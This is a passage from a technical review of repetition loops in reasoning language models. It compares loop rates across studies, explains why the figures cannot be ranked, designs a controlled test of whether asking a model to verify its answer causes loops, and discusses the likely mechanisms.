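Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, while Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and model size. Their results mostly agree for the models that both tested. From 7B to 32B, the loop rate of R1-distilled Qwen fell by 12 percentage points in both studies, from 49% to 37% on the AIME (Pipis) and from 62% to 50% on LoopBench (Duan). Pipis and colleagues saw a larger drop, from 76% to 49%, between 1.5B and 7B, but Duan and colleagues tested nothing smaller than 7B.

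Their conclusion also rests on comparisons between families, where differences in training can easily hide an effect of size. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which was distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, looped in 15% of LoopBench tasks, while R1-distilled Qwen 32B, which is four times as large, looped in 50%. Pipis and colleagues would also have found a much weaker relationship between size and looping if they had ignored families, as the results for OpenThinker-3 7B show.

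Adding the two kinds of loop together hides the effect further. In the Qwen3 family, statement loops fell from 10.4% to 4.3% as size increased from 8B to 32B, while numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%, so the total hardly changed. Numerical loops may have risen because larger models are more likely to write out hundreds of digits where smaller ones stop early, but that is a guess. For loops made of words, the evidence from both studies suggests that larger models within a family loop less, at least on reasoning problems.

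### Lists, design tasks and structured text

The results differ for long factual lists. In 2026, Lazaridis and colleagues tested four Gemma 4 models on eight list prompts, including the ones about *The Wire* and the constellations. They ran each prompt eight times with thinking on and eight with it off, at temperature 0.7 and without a repetition penalty. They then used six new prompts, four that reworded prompts that had caused loops and two that asked for the US states and the chemical elements. The table shows how many responses their detector flagged before they changed the models.

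| Gemma 4 model | First prompts, thinking on | First prompts, thinking off | New prompts, thinking on | New prompts, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 6 of 64 | 7 of 64 | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| E4B | 6 of 64 | 8 of 64 | 9 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
| 26B | 6 of 64 | 4 of 64 | 5 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| 31B | 13 of 64 | 1 of 64 | 13 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The largest model looped more than any other with thinking on, but almost never with thinking off. The difference was clearest for *The Wire*, where the 31B model looped in five of eight runs with thinking and in none without. Thinking had no consistent effect on the smaller models. The rule that larger models loop less in mathematics therefore does not carry over to recalling facts.

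The prompt mattered at least as much as the model. All 46 loops on the new prompts came from the four reworded ones. The prompts about US states and chemical elements produced no loops in 128 runs. The list of elements is longer than the list of constellations, so length alone is evidently not enough to cause a loop.

The counts with thinking off also include many responses that ended normally, which makes them bad answers but not repetition loops. On the new prompts, the detector flagged nine of the 48 E4B responses, but 47 of the 48 ended by themselves, so at least eight of the flagged ones did. Those were probably lists that filled up with one repeated entry and stopped at the last number, like the "Volans" list.

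The opposite problem affects the 31B model with thinking on. Only 11 of its 48 responses to the new prompts ended within the 1,536-token budget. The other 37 ran out of tokens, and the detector flagged only 13 responses in total, so at least 24 of those 37 were not counted.

The other imperfect baseline comes from computer-aided design (CAD). In *EXPCONCAD*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models turn short descriptions, such as "a flat plate with two circular through holes", into programs that build the object. With Qwen3.5-27B, their system fell into repetition in 8.5% of samples, or 10% when it could also look up lessons from earlier designs. With GPT-5, neither version looped. Both models ran at temperature zero with a 10,000-token limit. Qwen3.5-27B had thinking mode off, and GPT-5 used its minimal reasoning setting.

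The main test set has 200 descriptions. If the percentages refer to that set, they correspond to 17 and 20 loops, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5 would have had zero loops in 200 descriptions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

The verification prompt in this case instructs the model to think aloud with phrases like "Wait, let me check...", to propose a dimension and test it, and to try again until every constraint holds. It sets no limit on the number of attempts, so a model that never finds suitable dimensions has no instruction to stop. Liu and colleagues give loop rates only for versions of the system that use this prompt, so the loops could equally come from difficult descriptions or greedy decoding. They suspect limits in the model's reasoning ability. GPT-5 followed the same instructions without looping, so the wording alone does not make every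 model loop.

Loop rates also depend on the output format. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, compared prompts for prose with prompts for structured text, such as data records and lists of labelled values. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of prose responses and 21% of structured ones. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% and 16%. Three other models looped in between 1% and 34% of structured responses. A request to verify often asks for a checklist or a table of results, so it may raise the risk of a loop by changing the format, even if checking itself does not.

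### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Ranking the models by these figures in a single list would be a mistake, as the results for R1-distilled Qwen 7B show. The first two rows below come from Pipis and colleagues, the next two from Wolf and colleagues, and the rest from Duan and colleagues.

| Responses | Decoding | What counted as a loop | Loop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Greedy | A 30-gram at least 20 times | 49% |
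| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Greedy | A 10-gram at least 10 times | 74% |
| Failed attempts, AIME 2025 | Greedy | Returning to a rejected step | 52% |
| Failed attempts, AIME 2025 | Top-p | Returning to a rejected step | 38% |
| AIME 2025 | Temperature 0.1, repetition penalty | Repeated digits or sentences | 17% |
| AIME 2025 | Temperature 0.6, repetition penalty | Repeated digits or sentences | 7% |
| AIME 2025 | Temperature 1, repetition penalty | Repeated digits or sentences | 0% |
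| LoopBench | Temperature 0.6, repetition penalty | Repeated digits or sentences | 62% |

Loop rates for the same model range from 0% to 74% across studies that use largely the same competition problems. The studies differ in several other ways, so no single setting explains the whole range.

The choice of detector changes how the models rank as well as their measured rates. R1-distilled Qwen 7B looped more than OpenThinker-3 1.5B under the 30-gram rule (49% against 30%) but less under the looser 10-gram rule (74% against 84%). The rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4% under the 30-gram rule to 49% under the 10-gram rule. When Pipis and colleagues read responses that only the 10-gram rule had flagged, nearly all were false alarms, such as solutions that kept using the same algebraic expression. That rule would therefore overstate looping in a model that writes out its algebra carefully.

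Changing the sampling settings can change which model loops more. On LoopBench at temperature 0.1, R1-distilled Qwen 7B looped in 92% of tasks and Phi-4-reasoning in 53%. At temperature 1, the rates were 19% and 48%. Phi-4-reasoning's numerical loops became more common as the temperature rose, increasing from 20% to 39%. Duan and colleagues also let the sampler choose from more tokens at higher temperatures, so temperature may not be the only cause. The task can also change which model loops more. In Chen and Wang's results, Llama-3.1-8B looped more than Qwen3-4B on prose but less on structured text.

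With a small token budget, a run can end before a loop starts. Lazaridis and colleagues found that when they raised the budget from 1,536 tokens to between 4,000 and 8,000, the two larger Gemma 4 models often got stuck correcting themselves on difficult factual prompts. A loop rate measured at 1,536 tokens would miss much of this behavior. Comparing it with a rate from Pipis and colleagues would be especially misleading, because their models had about 20 times as many tokens.

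A loop rate measured on a full-precision model may also be too high or too low for a quantised copy. Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, which slightly changes the score of every possible next token. Under greedy decoding, a slight change can swap the two most probable tokens, after which the rest of the response can be completely different. Even without changing the model, Pipis and colleagues got two different solutions when they had QwQ-32B continue the same text greedily five times, one correct and one that missed a case.

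## Testing whether the request to verify causes the loop

No published study seems to have isolated the request to verify and counted the loops, so the evidence that the request causes them is indirect. Some experiments change the wording of a request but report only accuracy or length. Others make a model check its answer many times but have no comparison group that does something else.

### Experiments that changed only the wording

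Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) used the closest design in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*. They gave two small models arithmetic problems with deliberately flawed solutions, added one word or symbol to the end of each solution, and let the models continue. The table shows the average share of correct final answers.

| Added text | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
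| "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Check" | 39.7% | 58.6% |
| "#", "%" or an end-of-text token | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| "Answer", "Result" or "Output" | 5.1% | 14.7% |

The problem and the flawed solution stay the same, so the added text must have caused the differences. Chang and colleagues report only accuracy, but counting loops in the same responses would have largely settled the question for these two models. Their models also corrected someone else's mistakes, whereas a user who types "verify your answer" is asking the model to check its own answer, which is often right.

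Muennighoff and colleagues made a similar comparison using their model's own reasoning. They blocked the end-of-thinking token twice and inserted "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" or nothing. Accuracy on the 30 AIME problems was 53.3% with "Wait" and 50% with each of the other three, a difference of one problem. Inserting nothing is a useful control because it separates the effect of the word from the effect of keeping the model from finishing. However, they compared only accuracy, so the results don't show whether "Wait" leads to more loops than blocking the token alone.

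Muennighoff and colleagues' model also looped without any inserted words. They mention that capping its reasoning at about 30,000 tokens slightly improved its scores, because it could then give its best guess when stuck in an infinite loop. In another test, they told the model to use up to 512 steps, and its response overflowed the context window on 12 of the 30 AIME problems. However, the instruction asked for more steps, not for a check, and some of the 12 responses may have been long without looping.

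*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) provides newer evidence on length. Models first worked on olympiad problems with a long passage of Shakespeare in front of each problem. Rodionov and colleagues then removed the passage, added "Wait, let's check everything again." to the finished chains of thought, and let the models continue. Mean reasoning length rose from 6,252 to 10,301 tokens in Gemma 4 31B and from 16,415 to 19,865 in Qwen3.5-27B. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.8% and from 67.8% to 69.3%, respectively.

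These averages limit how common endless loops could have been. If each model had 32,000 tokens left when the check began, an average increase of about 4,000 tokens would mean that at most 13% of the checks used all of them, and only if the other checks used none. The true rate could also be zero.

A general instruction to think harder had even less effect. The strongest such prompt Rodionov and colleagues tried made reasoning about 15% longer in Gemma 4 31B and 14% longer in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It made no difference in Qwen3.5-27B.

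An instruction to check changes which tokens a model is likely to write next. *DoubtLess* (2026) describes a method that gives a small model the same problem and partial solution under two instructions that differ only in their last sentence: one ends with a request for brevity and the other with a request to double-check every step. In the paper's example, the two sets of predictions hardly differ until the first answer appears, then diverge where re-checking begins. A request to verify could plausibly start a loop at this point, but making another check more likely doesn't necessarily make the model check endlessly.

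Other comparisons are less directly relevant. *When to Rethink* (2026) reports that changing only the verification prompt clearly affects how well image-reading models judge their own answers, and that adding verification questions does not reliably help. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) added a self-reflection step to 13 models that were following simple rules, such as a minimum word count. Accuracy rose in ten models and fell in three, including a drop from 40.7% to 34.9% in Llama-3.2-1B. A drop in accuracy alone does not show that a model looped, because accuracy also falls when a model replaces right answers with wrong ones.

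### Asking again and again

The closest measured equivalent of the 408 example is in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*. Guojun Wu added "Wait" to each model's answer to an AIME problem, collected the new response, and then added "Wait" again. In DeepSeek-V3, 86.7% of the responses to the second "Wait" were word-for-word copies of the response to the first. The rate was 55.6% in R1-distilled Qwen 32B, 12% in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 1.1% in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Often the model wrote something like "Let's re-check this" and then repeated the same solution.

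This shows that a check can consist entirely of copying. But Wu's program added the second "Wait" after the model had finished its first re-check, so these copies are not evidence that the model would have kept going by itself. The experiment also had no neutral request for comparison, such as "Continue", which might have produced just as many copies.

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) showed three older models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) their last answer and asked them to improve or correct it, ten times in a row. The experiment included 144 sequences of arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks. DeVilling measured the change between versions by edit distance, scaled so that 0 means identical texts. Without outside help, the average change fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The drop was 84% for Claude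 3 Haiku, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed the same or fell slightly.

Half of the sequences included one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a looked-up fact. The average change then rose by 28%, from 0.148 to 0.190. This increase is unsurprising, since the model had something new to write about.

The experiment provides little evidence about endless loops, because the number of rounds was fixed at ten and DeVilling notes that the models do stop when prompted. The models were also told not to add new information, which would make successive versions more alike whether or not self-criticism has that effect. Even so, only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unaided sequences settled at an average change below 0.05, so most never got close to exact repetition.

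Responses can also get shorter with repeated checking. *Double-Checker* (2025) describes a 7B reasoning model trained to criticise and refine its own answers. On the 2024 AIME, its first answers averaged 13,500 tokens, and the next three rounds averaged 4,600, 3,600 and 3,100. If one in ten responses in the last round had looped for 30,000 tokens, those loops would have accounted for 3,000 of the 3,100-token average. Endless loops must therefore have been rare in that round, although a model without this training might behave differently.

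### Repeated mistakes and empty checks

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new trick questions for a psychology test without copying existing ones. When a question broke the rules, the model explained the failure, wrote itself some advice and tried again. In 484 of 567 failed second attempts (85.36%), the new question failed in the same way as the original. This looks like strong evidence that reflection makes models repeat themselves.

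The 567 attempts exclude the successful ones. The models' first attempts produced 197 invalid questions, and there were four ways of retrying. If every invalid question went through all four, there were 788 second attempts, and about 61% of them repeated the original type of failure. Most failures belonged to a few common types, so 74.69% of the failed attempts would have repeated the original type by chance. The actual share was about 11 percentage points higher.

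One of the four methods asked for a replacement without any reflection. Its failed attempts repeated the original type of failure 88.8% of the time, compared with 83.6% to 84.7% for the three methods with reflection. The differences are too small to be reliable, but they don't suggest that reflection caused the repetition. These rates also don't measure repeated text, because two plagiarised questions count as the same type of failure even if they share no words.

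Yin (2026), in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, tested whether telling models to verify leads them to do so. The models had to evaluate flawed claims, such as one about user satisfaction with an app that was based on replies from 0.32% of its users. Some prompts included a seven-step protocol that told the models to predict the result, check the data, verify key results by another method and state the limits of their conclusion. The four larger models used the protocol's headings in all 60 responses when given the protocol, and in none of 60 under an ordinary prompt. In each group, they carried out a diagnostic check in only one response.

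The standard for a diagnostic check was strict and a little odd. One response used a report's own figures to refute its claim and did not qualify, while another qualified with a wrongly calculated interval. Still, the protocol changed the appearance of every response but had no visible effect on the number of checks. The invented response about 408 has the same fault. However, Yin did not count loops, and the limit of 2,048 tokens per response would have hidden any that started late.

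*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a real example of this loop, in which the correct answer is 49 and the model keeps reaffirming its work without stopping. Duan and colleagues also report that reflective phrases often come just before sentences start to repeat, and they compared 50 looping samples with 50 normal ones. But getting stuck on a problem might cause both the reflective phrase and the loop, in which case asking for reflection would not cause the loop.

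None of this establishes that a request to verify raises the loop rate. A fairly simple experiment could.

### A test of the request itself

You can test whether the request to verify causes the loop by collecting answers that the model finished normally, on the kind of questions that matter to you, and then continuing each one in three ways.

| Group | What follows the draft answer |
|---|---|
| Verification | "Please verify the answer you gave above." |
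| Neutral | "Please explain the answer you gave above." |
| Nothing | No new message, and the model can continue or stop |

The first two messages differ by one word. Both are requests to go over the working again, but only the first is a request to check whether the answer is right. If the verification group loops more often than the neutral group, the request to verify causes the extra loops. If these two groups loop equally often, and more often than the third, any request to go over the working again has the same effect.

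For the third group, the program removes the end-of-response token from the draft and samples again. Most responses will end immediately. The few that continue show how often the model would have looped without a new message.

The neutral message has to match the verification message in length because even irrelevant text changes how much a model checks. Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished chains of thought and had Qwen3-32B write 64 new ones. The model finished its reasoning in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, in 26% with 128 tokens of irrelevant text in front, and in 46% with 16,000. A long verification prompt might therefore suppress some checking just because it is long. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which tests a method for stopping loops, already uses a similar placebo that disturbs the model's token scores as often as the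 method does, but regardless of whether the text is repeating.

Each group should use several wordings. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, Gemma3-4B was correct 25% of the time after an end-of-text token and 43% of the time after "%", although neither was meant to convey information. With only one wording per group, a difference this large could come from the wording alone and be mistaken for an effect of the request to verify.

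The temperature, other sampling settings and token budget must be the same in all groups. The seeds (the numbers that initialise the sampler's random choices) should also be the same, but this will not make the responses comparable token by token. Yin found that identical seeds did not always reproduce the same text, even with the same prompt. The comparison is fair because every group starts from the same drafts. Running the three groups in random order prevents a change in the server or its load from affecting only one of them.

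If the request to verify is part of the original prompt, the drafts cannot be fixed in advance, because the request may also change the first answer. Experimenters can instead compare complete responses generated with "Verify your answer before you finish" to those generated with "Explain your answer before you finish".

### What to count

The test should count both loops and truncated responses. On a set of 5,000 programming problems, *SEER* (2025) reports that a reasoning model looped in 55.1% of responses and ran out of tokens in 56.5%, so nearly all the truncations could have been loops. But many of the truncated Qwen3.5-4B responses described earlier had no detected loop. Someone who does not know which group each response belongs to should read at least a sample of the truncated responses that the detector did not flag.

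The loop detector must not count phrases that are a normal part of checking an answer. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) classifies a response as looping if it contains more than 20 self-correction phrases, among other criteria. A request to verify produces such phrases, so this rule would classify more responses as looping in the verification group even if every response ended. For one of the paper's models, 42.5% of the responses classified as looping gave the right answer, which suggests that many of them ended.

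Measuring accuracy shows whether the check is worth the risk of a loop. Wrong drafts that became right and right drafts that became wrong need separate counts, because the two can cancel out. The annotation rules in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) can be used to judge individual checks. Under these rules, a check was necessary if it found an error and led to a correction, and unnecessary if it only confirmed what was already there.

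Finally, calculate loops per thousand tokens, because a longer response has more opportunities to start looping. Count only the tokens before each loop begins, or the loops themselves will inflate the total. Suppose there are 400 responses in each group, with 24 loops after the verification request and 8 after the neutral one. If the verification responses average 900 tokens before they end or start to loop, and the neutral ones average 300, the rates are

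24 / 360 = 0.067 and 8 / 120 = 0.067 loops per thousand tokens.

The request to verify still caused 16 extra loops in this example, and the user has to pay for them. But it did so by making the responses longer, and an equally long explanation would probably have carried the same risk. The calculation is rough because loops may be more likely to start late in a response than early.

Comparing only responses of similar length would be a mistake because it would exclude most of the loops. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) uses this kind of matching in a different experiment and treats it as a robustness check, since it excludes the pairs in which the treatment changed the length most.

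### How many responses are needed

Suppose the true loop rates are 2% after the neutral request and 6% after the request to verify. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent responses in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0564) / 0.0016 ≈ 370.

That means only about 7 loops in one group and 22 in the other. An exact test, which is safer with such small counts, needs about 420 responses per group. The table gives the approximate number for other pairs of rates.

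| Neutral | Verification | Responses per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 6% | 370 |
| 2% | 10% | 130 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 30% | 40% | 350 |

A small test can find no loops even when the model sometimes loops. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 50 independent runs is (1 − p)^50, which is about 5% when p is 5.8%. So a model with no loops in 50 runs could still loop about once in every 17 responses.

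These calculations treat the responses as independent, but repeated responses to the same question are not, because some questions cause loops almost every time and others never do. Yin had a similar problem. Across all the models and prompts, all seven diagnostic checks occurred on just one of the three tasks, so they are better evidence about that task than about verification in general.

If each question has m responses, and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same question, the required number of responses grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 responses per question and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so 370 becomes about 2,500 responses from 125 questions. One response to each of 370 questions would give the same precision with far fewer responses. Under greedy decoding, ρ is close to 1, so the factor is close to 20.

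Using the same drafts in every group recovers some of this loss, because a question that always causes loops will cause them in every group and won't affect the difference between groups. The uncertainty can be calculated by taking the difference between the groups for each question, then repeatedly drawing questions at random with replacement and recalculating the average difference. Drawing individual responses instead would make the result look more certain than it is.

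Testing a single conversation that keeps looping takes far fewer runs. If the conversation loops in 10 of 20 runs after "verify" and 1 of 20 after "explain", a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. The result applies only to that conversation, but that may be all the user wants to know about.

### Other causes to rule out

The first thing to check is the chat format. If a program marks follow-up messages incorrectly, the verification and neutral groups will both loop, while the group without a new message will not. Someone who compared only the verification group with the group without a new message would wrongly conclude that the request to verify caused the loop.

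The software that runs a model can affect looping as much as the prompt does. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B looped in 13% of runs in one program and in under 1% in another, with identical weights. A 7B Qwen model showed no such difference. Testing the request to verify in one program and the neutral request in another could therefore show a large difference caused only by the software.

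*TrimR* (2025) reports that loops often persist despite changes to the sampling settings, especially in quantised models and long responses. If all the groups use the same quantised model, or all use greedy decoding, the comparison is still fair, but the result may not carry over to other settings. It therefore makes sense to test the version of the model and the temperature that will be used in practice.

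Ordinary usage logs are unreliable for this test, mainly because people are more likely to ask for a check when a question is hard or an answer looks wrong, and most of the reasoning models described earlier loop more on hard problems. Loops could therefore be more common in the logs after "verify your answer" even if the request had no effect. Using the same drafts in every group removes this bias, but the drafts should still include easy questions and correct answers, because the request may affect them differently.

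## Why being asked to check can start a loop

Researchers have found several ways a model can get stuck while checking its work. They studied either small models trained on artificial puzzles or larger models that started checking without being asked. Applying their results to a model that a user has told to "verify your answer" is therefore an inference, and it is more plausible for some explanations than for others.

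### Restating is easier than making progress

While checking an answer, a model can either do something new, such as working out 17 × 24 by another method, or restate something already in the text. Pipis and colleagues argue that a model may keep restating even if most of its training examples continue with a new step, because the correct new step is hard to tell apart from several wrong ones.

Suppose a student model learns from a teacher's chains of thought, and a decision comes up in n different situations, all equally common. In situation i, the teacher takes the step that makes progress there, a_i, with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it takes an easy step a_0, such as restating a fact, with probability p. If the student cannot tell the situations apart, it has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q_0 for the easy step and q_1 to q_n for the hard ones. Training minimises the average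 loss

L = −p ln q_0 − [(1 − p)/n] × (ln q_1 + … + ln q_n),

where the probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, a small increase in any one of them has to lower the loss at the same rate μ, or else shifting probability from one step to another would lower it further. This means that

p/q_0 = μ and (1 − p)/(n q_i) = μ,

so q_0 = p/μ and q_i = (1 − p)/(nμ). Together these add up to 1/μ, which must equal 1, so μ = 1. The easy step keeps its full probability p, while each hard step gets only (1 − p)/n. This result is Proposition 3.1 in the paper. The table shows what happens when p = 0.3.

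| Hard steps the student cannot tell apart | Easy step | Each hard step | Greedy decoding picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | The right step |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | A hard step, right half the time |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | The easy step |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.14 | The easy step |

When there are five hard steps, the student still gives them a combined probability of 70%. But greedy decoding picks the single most likely step, and the easy step is more likely than any one of the hard steps. If the easy step leads back to the same decision, the student picks it again and never leaves the loop.

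To test this, Pipis and colleagues used a puzzle on a "star graph", in which five arms, each four steps long, lead away from a central point called the root. A separate starting point connects only to the root. The model receives a list of all the connections and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write out a walk from the start to the goal. In the training examples, each step moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back and moving along an arm, where there is only one way forward, are easy to learn, but choosing the right arm at the root is hard.

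A model that cannot tell the five arms apart should give each a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, less than the 0.3 for jumping back. Under greedy decoding, it should then walk to the root, jump back to the start, and repeat. A model with 85 million parameters, trained from scratch on this puzzle, often did this. In the corrected version of the experiment, it reached the goal in only 5.48% of greedy runs, although picking an arm at random would succeed 20% of the time. When the arms were two steps long, which makes the right one easier to learn, the looping disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect. The training walks jumped back with the same probability for both arm lengths, so the jumps alone did not cause the loops.

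The mechanism requires a hard step and an easy step that takes the model back to where it was. It could explain why reasoning models, whose training data contain many such returns, loop more than chat models. It would also explain why smaller models in a family loop more than larger ones, since they can tell fewer situations apart.

The evidence from real models is less direct, because nobody can list every possible next step and its probability. Pipis and colleagues returned to the letter-pairs problem, on which OpenThinker-3 1.5B got stuck and its teacher, QwQ-32B, did not. They sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, starting just before the final loop, and had GPT-5 judge whether each contained an insight needed for the solution. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in only one of the student's.

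A loop in the same student's work on the eight-digit numbers looks much more like a check. At one point the model had to find sets of three different digits from 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 that add up to 17, and it found all three sets. It then needed only to count them and move on, but it kept rewriting "7 + 6 + 4 = 17, 7 + 5 + 5 = no". Each copy was correct. QwQ-32B also got stuck in all five of its greedy continuations from this point, perhaps because the text it was continuing was already so repetitive.

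After a verification prompt, restating the answer would be the easy step. In the invented example, the model can copy "The answer is 408" from the text, but to actually check the answer it has to choose a method, such as splitting 24 into 20 and 4, subtracting 17 from 17 × 25, or dividing 408 by 24. If copying has a probability of 0.3 and five methods share the rest equally, each method has a probability of only 0.14, so greedy decoding copies the answer.

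This mapping is an inference, since nobody has measured these probabilities after a verification prompt. It also treats each step as a single choice, but greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If all five methods began with the same token, that token would have a probability of 0.7, and the model would start a real check. A request to verify could also prevent a loop if it made one particular method more likely than copying.

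### Returning to the same mistake

A model can also do real work between repetitions and still loop if it makes the same wrong choice each time it starts again. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in a version of the puzzle with no hard decision. Each training walk followed one of the five arms, picked at random, to its end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. The next arm was again picked at random from all five, so a model that learned the walks perfectly would always give each arm a probability of 0.2.

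The trained model came close to this, with typical errors of about 0.05. But it tended to slightly favour the same arms on later visits to the root as on the first, and greedy decoding turned that slight preference into a fixed choice. On average, the model visited the arm it chose most often almost 12 times, and it reached the goal in only 44% of runs.

From one visit to the root to the next, the most probable choice stayed the same 80.46% of the time, and the second most probable choice stayed the same 60.29% of the time. Copying from the earlier text could explain the first figure but not the second, because greedy decoding never takes the second most probable choice. At least part of the preference must therefore come from what the model learned.

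In a variant with ten arms, the arm that just failed can even become the most likely next choice. Here the training walks took the correct arm with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong arms with probability 0.125. Suppose the student cannot tell the arms apart until it has tried one. After a failed attempt, it can identify that arm from the text and gives it probability 0.125, as for a wrong arm in training. The other nine arms share the remaining 0.875, about 0.097 each, so greedy decoding picks the failed arm again.

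Pipis and colleagues offer this calculation as a possible explanation, and the results fit it well. The most probable choice stayed the same between visits 95% of the time, and only 15% of greedy runs reached the goal.

The problem about eight-digit numbers shows what this may look like in a real model. OpenThinker-3 1.5B correctly worked out that the odd-position digits must add up to 18, and so must the even-position digits. It then set aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18. That would make the last digit 0, which is not allowed. The model reached this contradiction, derived the sum of 18 again, and repeated the same mistake about five more times.

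Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each model, starting at the first contradiction. QwQ-32B corrected the mistake in all 50, and the student corrected it in 19. A gap this large suggests that the correction was hard for the student, as in the ten-arm variant, and that a slight fixed preference was not the only cause.

This explanation fits checks that find a problem. For example, the model that got both 10,007 and 9,997 for the same sum might repeat the same steps and reach the same contradiction each time it tried to resolve the difference. The explanation fits the loop about 408 less well, because the walks in the puzzle end once they reach the goal, and 408 is already correct.

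The closest measurement involving a repeated prompt to check comes from Guojun Wu's experiment, in which most of DeepSeek-V3's responses to a second "Wait" were exact copies of its responses to the first. Either a persistent preference or simple copying from the text could produce these copies, and we can't tell from the experiment which one did.

### Words such as "But" and "Wait"

Asking a model to double-check its answer makes it more likely to write words such as "Wait" and "But", and Duan and colleagues suggest that these words help start loops. They studied words that often open a sentence where many continuations are likely, including "Maybe" and "Alternatively", and measured how much attention the model gave them. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction.

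In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal samples, both the number of these words and their share of the attention were higher just before a loop began than earlier in the same responses, during the loop, or in the normal samples. Duan and colleagues conclude that the words take up so much attention that the model stops making progress and keeps reflecting.

The attention result is weaker evidence than it seems, because these words' higher share of the attention could be largely due to there being more of them. If a passage contains twice as many, their combined share will usually rise even if each word gets no more attention than before.

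The words may also be a symptom of being stuck. Duan and colleagues say the trigger is an impasse, in which the model cannot find a solution but does not stop. Typical sentences from the looping responses include "Wait, maybe I misread the problem. Let me check again." and "This is getting too complicated."

Adding or removing the words is a better test of whether they are a cause. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* describes an experiment that removed some of them by setting the probability of "wait" to zero whenever it was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the average response of R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B on four sets of mathematics problems fell from 8,238 to 6,694 tokens, and accuracy barely changed, from 64.9% to 64.2%. In four larger models, the best thresholds shortened responses by 8% to 14%.

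So these words do make responses longer. The paper also reports that suppressing them partly solves the looping problem, but it gives no loop rates. If each avoided loop saved 25,000 tokens, avoiding loops in 6% of responses would account for the whole reduction in the 1.5B model's average response length, but so would making every response slightly shorter. Muennighoff and colleagues, who ran the opposite experiment by inserting "Wait", also give no loop rates.

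Checking words may cause loops, or they may only be a sign that a model is stuck. For verification prompts, the difference matters most on easy questions, where nobody has published a comparison of the two explanations. If the words cause loops, asking a model to double-check 17 × 24 is risky, because the request brings those words into the text. If they are only a sign of being stuck, the request should be harmless, because the model isn't stuck on that question.

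Duan and colleagues attribute loops of repeated digits to calculations whose correct result is repetitive, such as a square root followed by a long row of zeros. A request to check such a result could start a loop just by making the model write out the digits again.

### Checks that only confirm

Many checks in a chain of thought only confirm what the model has already written. The paper on suppressing "wait" calls these self-affirmation reflections. It used a larger model to pick them out of R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B's solutions to 500 mathematics problems. On 20 problems that people had also labelled, the larger model was right 80.6% of the time.

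Models often start an unnecessary check when the choice between checking and moving on is close. On average, the first word of a confirming reflection, such as "Wait", was less probable than the first word of other reflections. The authors also replaced the first word in a sample of reflections with each of the eight most probable words and let the model continue. When the original reflection was a confirming one, some continuations checked something and others went on with the solution, whereas for other reflections most continuations checked something. In one case, the model had already given the correct answer and could either finish or check again.

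A request to verify could tip such a decision, as the example in *DoubtLess* suggests, but this alone would rarely produce an endless loop. Suppose that after each confirmation the model starts another check with probability q. If q stays the same, the expected number of further checks is q/(1 − q), so a request that raised q from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase that number from one to nine. But even at 0.9, the chance of 200 further checks is less than one in a billion. The loop about 408 would require either greedy decoding or a q that rises with each repetition.

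In the trace where a model keeps confirming the correct answer, 49, the word that begins each confirmation becomes more probable as the confirmations accumulate (the next section explains why). The authors removed such repeated endings before calculating their main statistics because the rising probabilities would have distorted the results. Their finding about close decisions therefore describes how unnecessary checks begin, and the trace shows how those checks can become a loop.

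The answer is right, as in the invented loop about 408, and the model has nothing left to correct. But the trace is a single example, and the model was solving a problem, not responding to a follow-up request.

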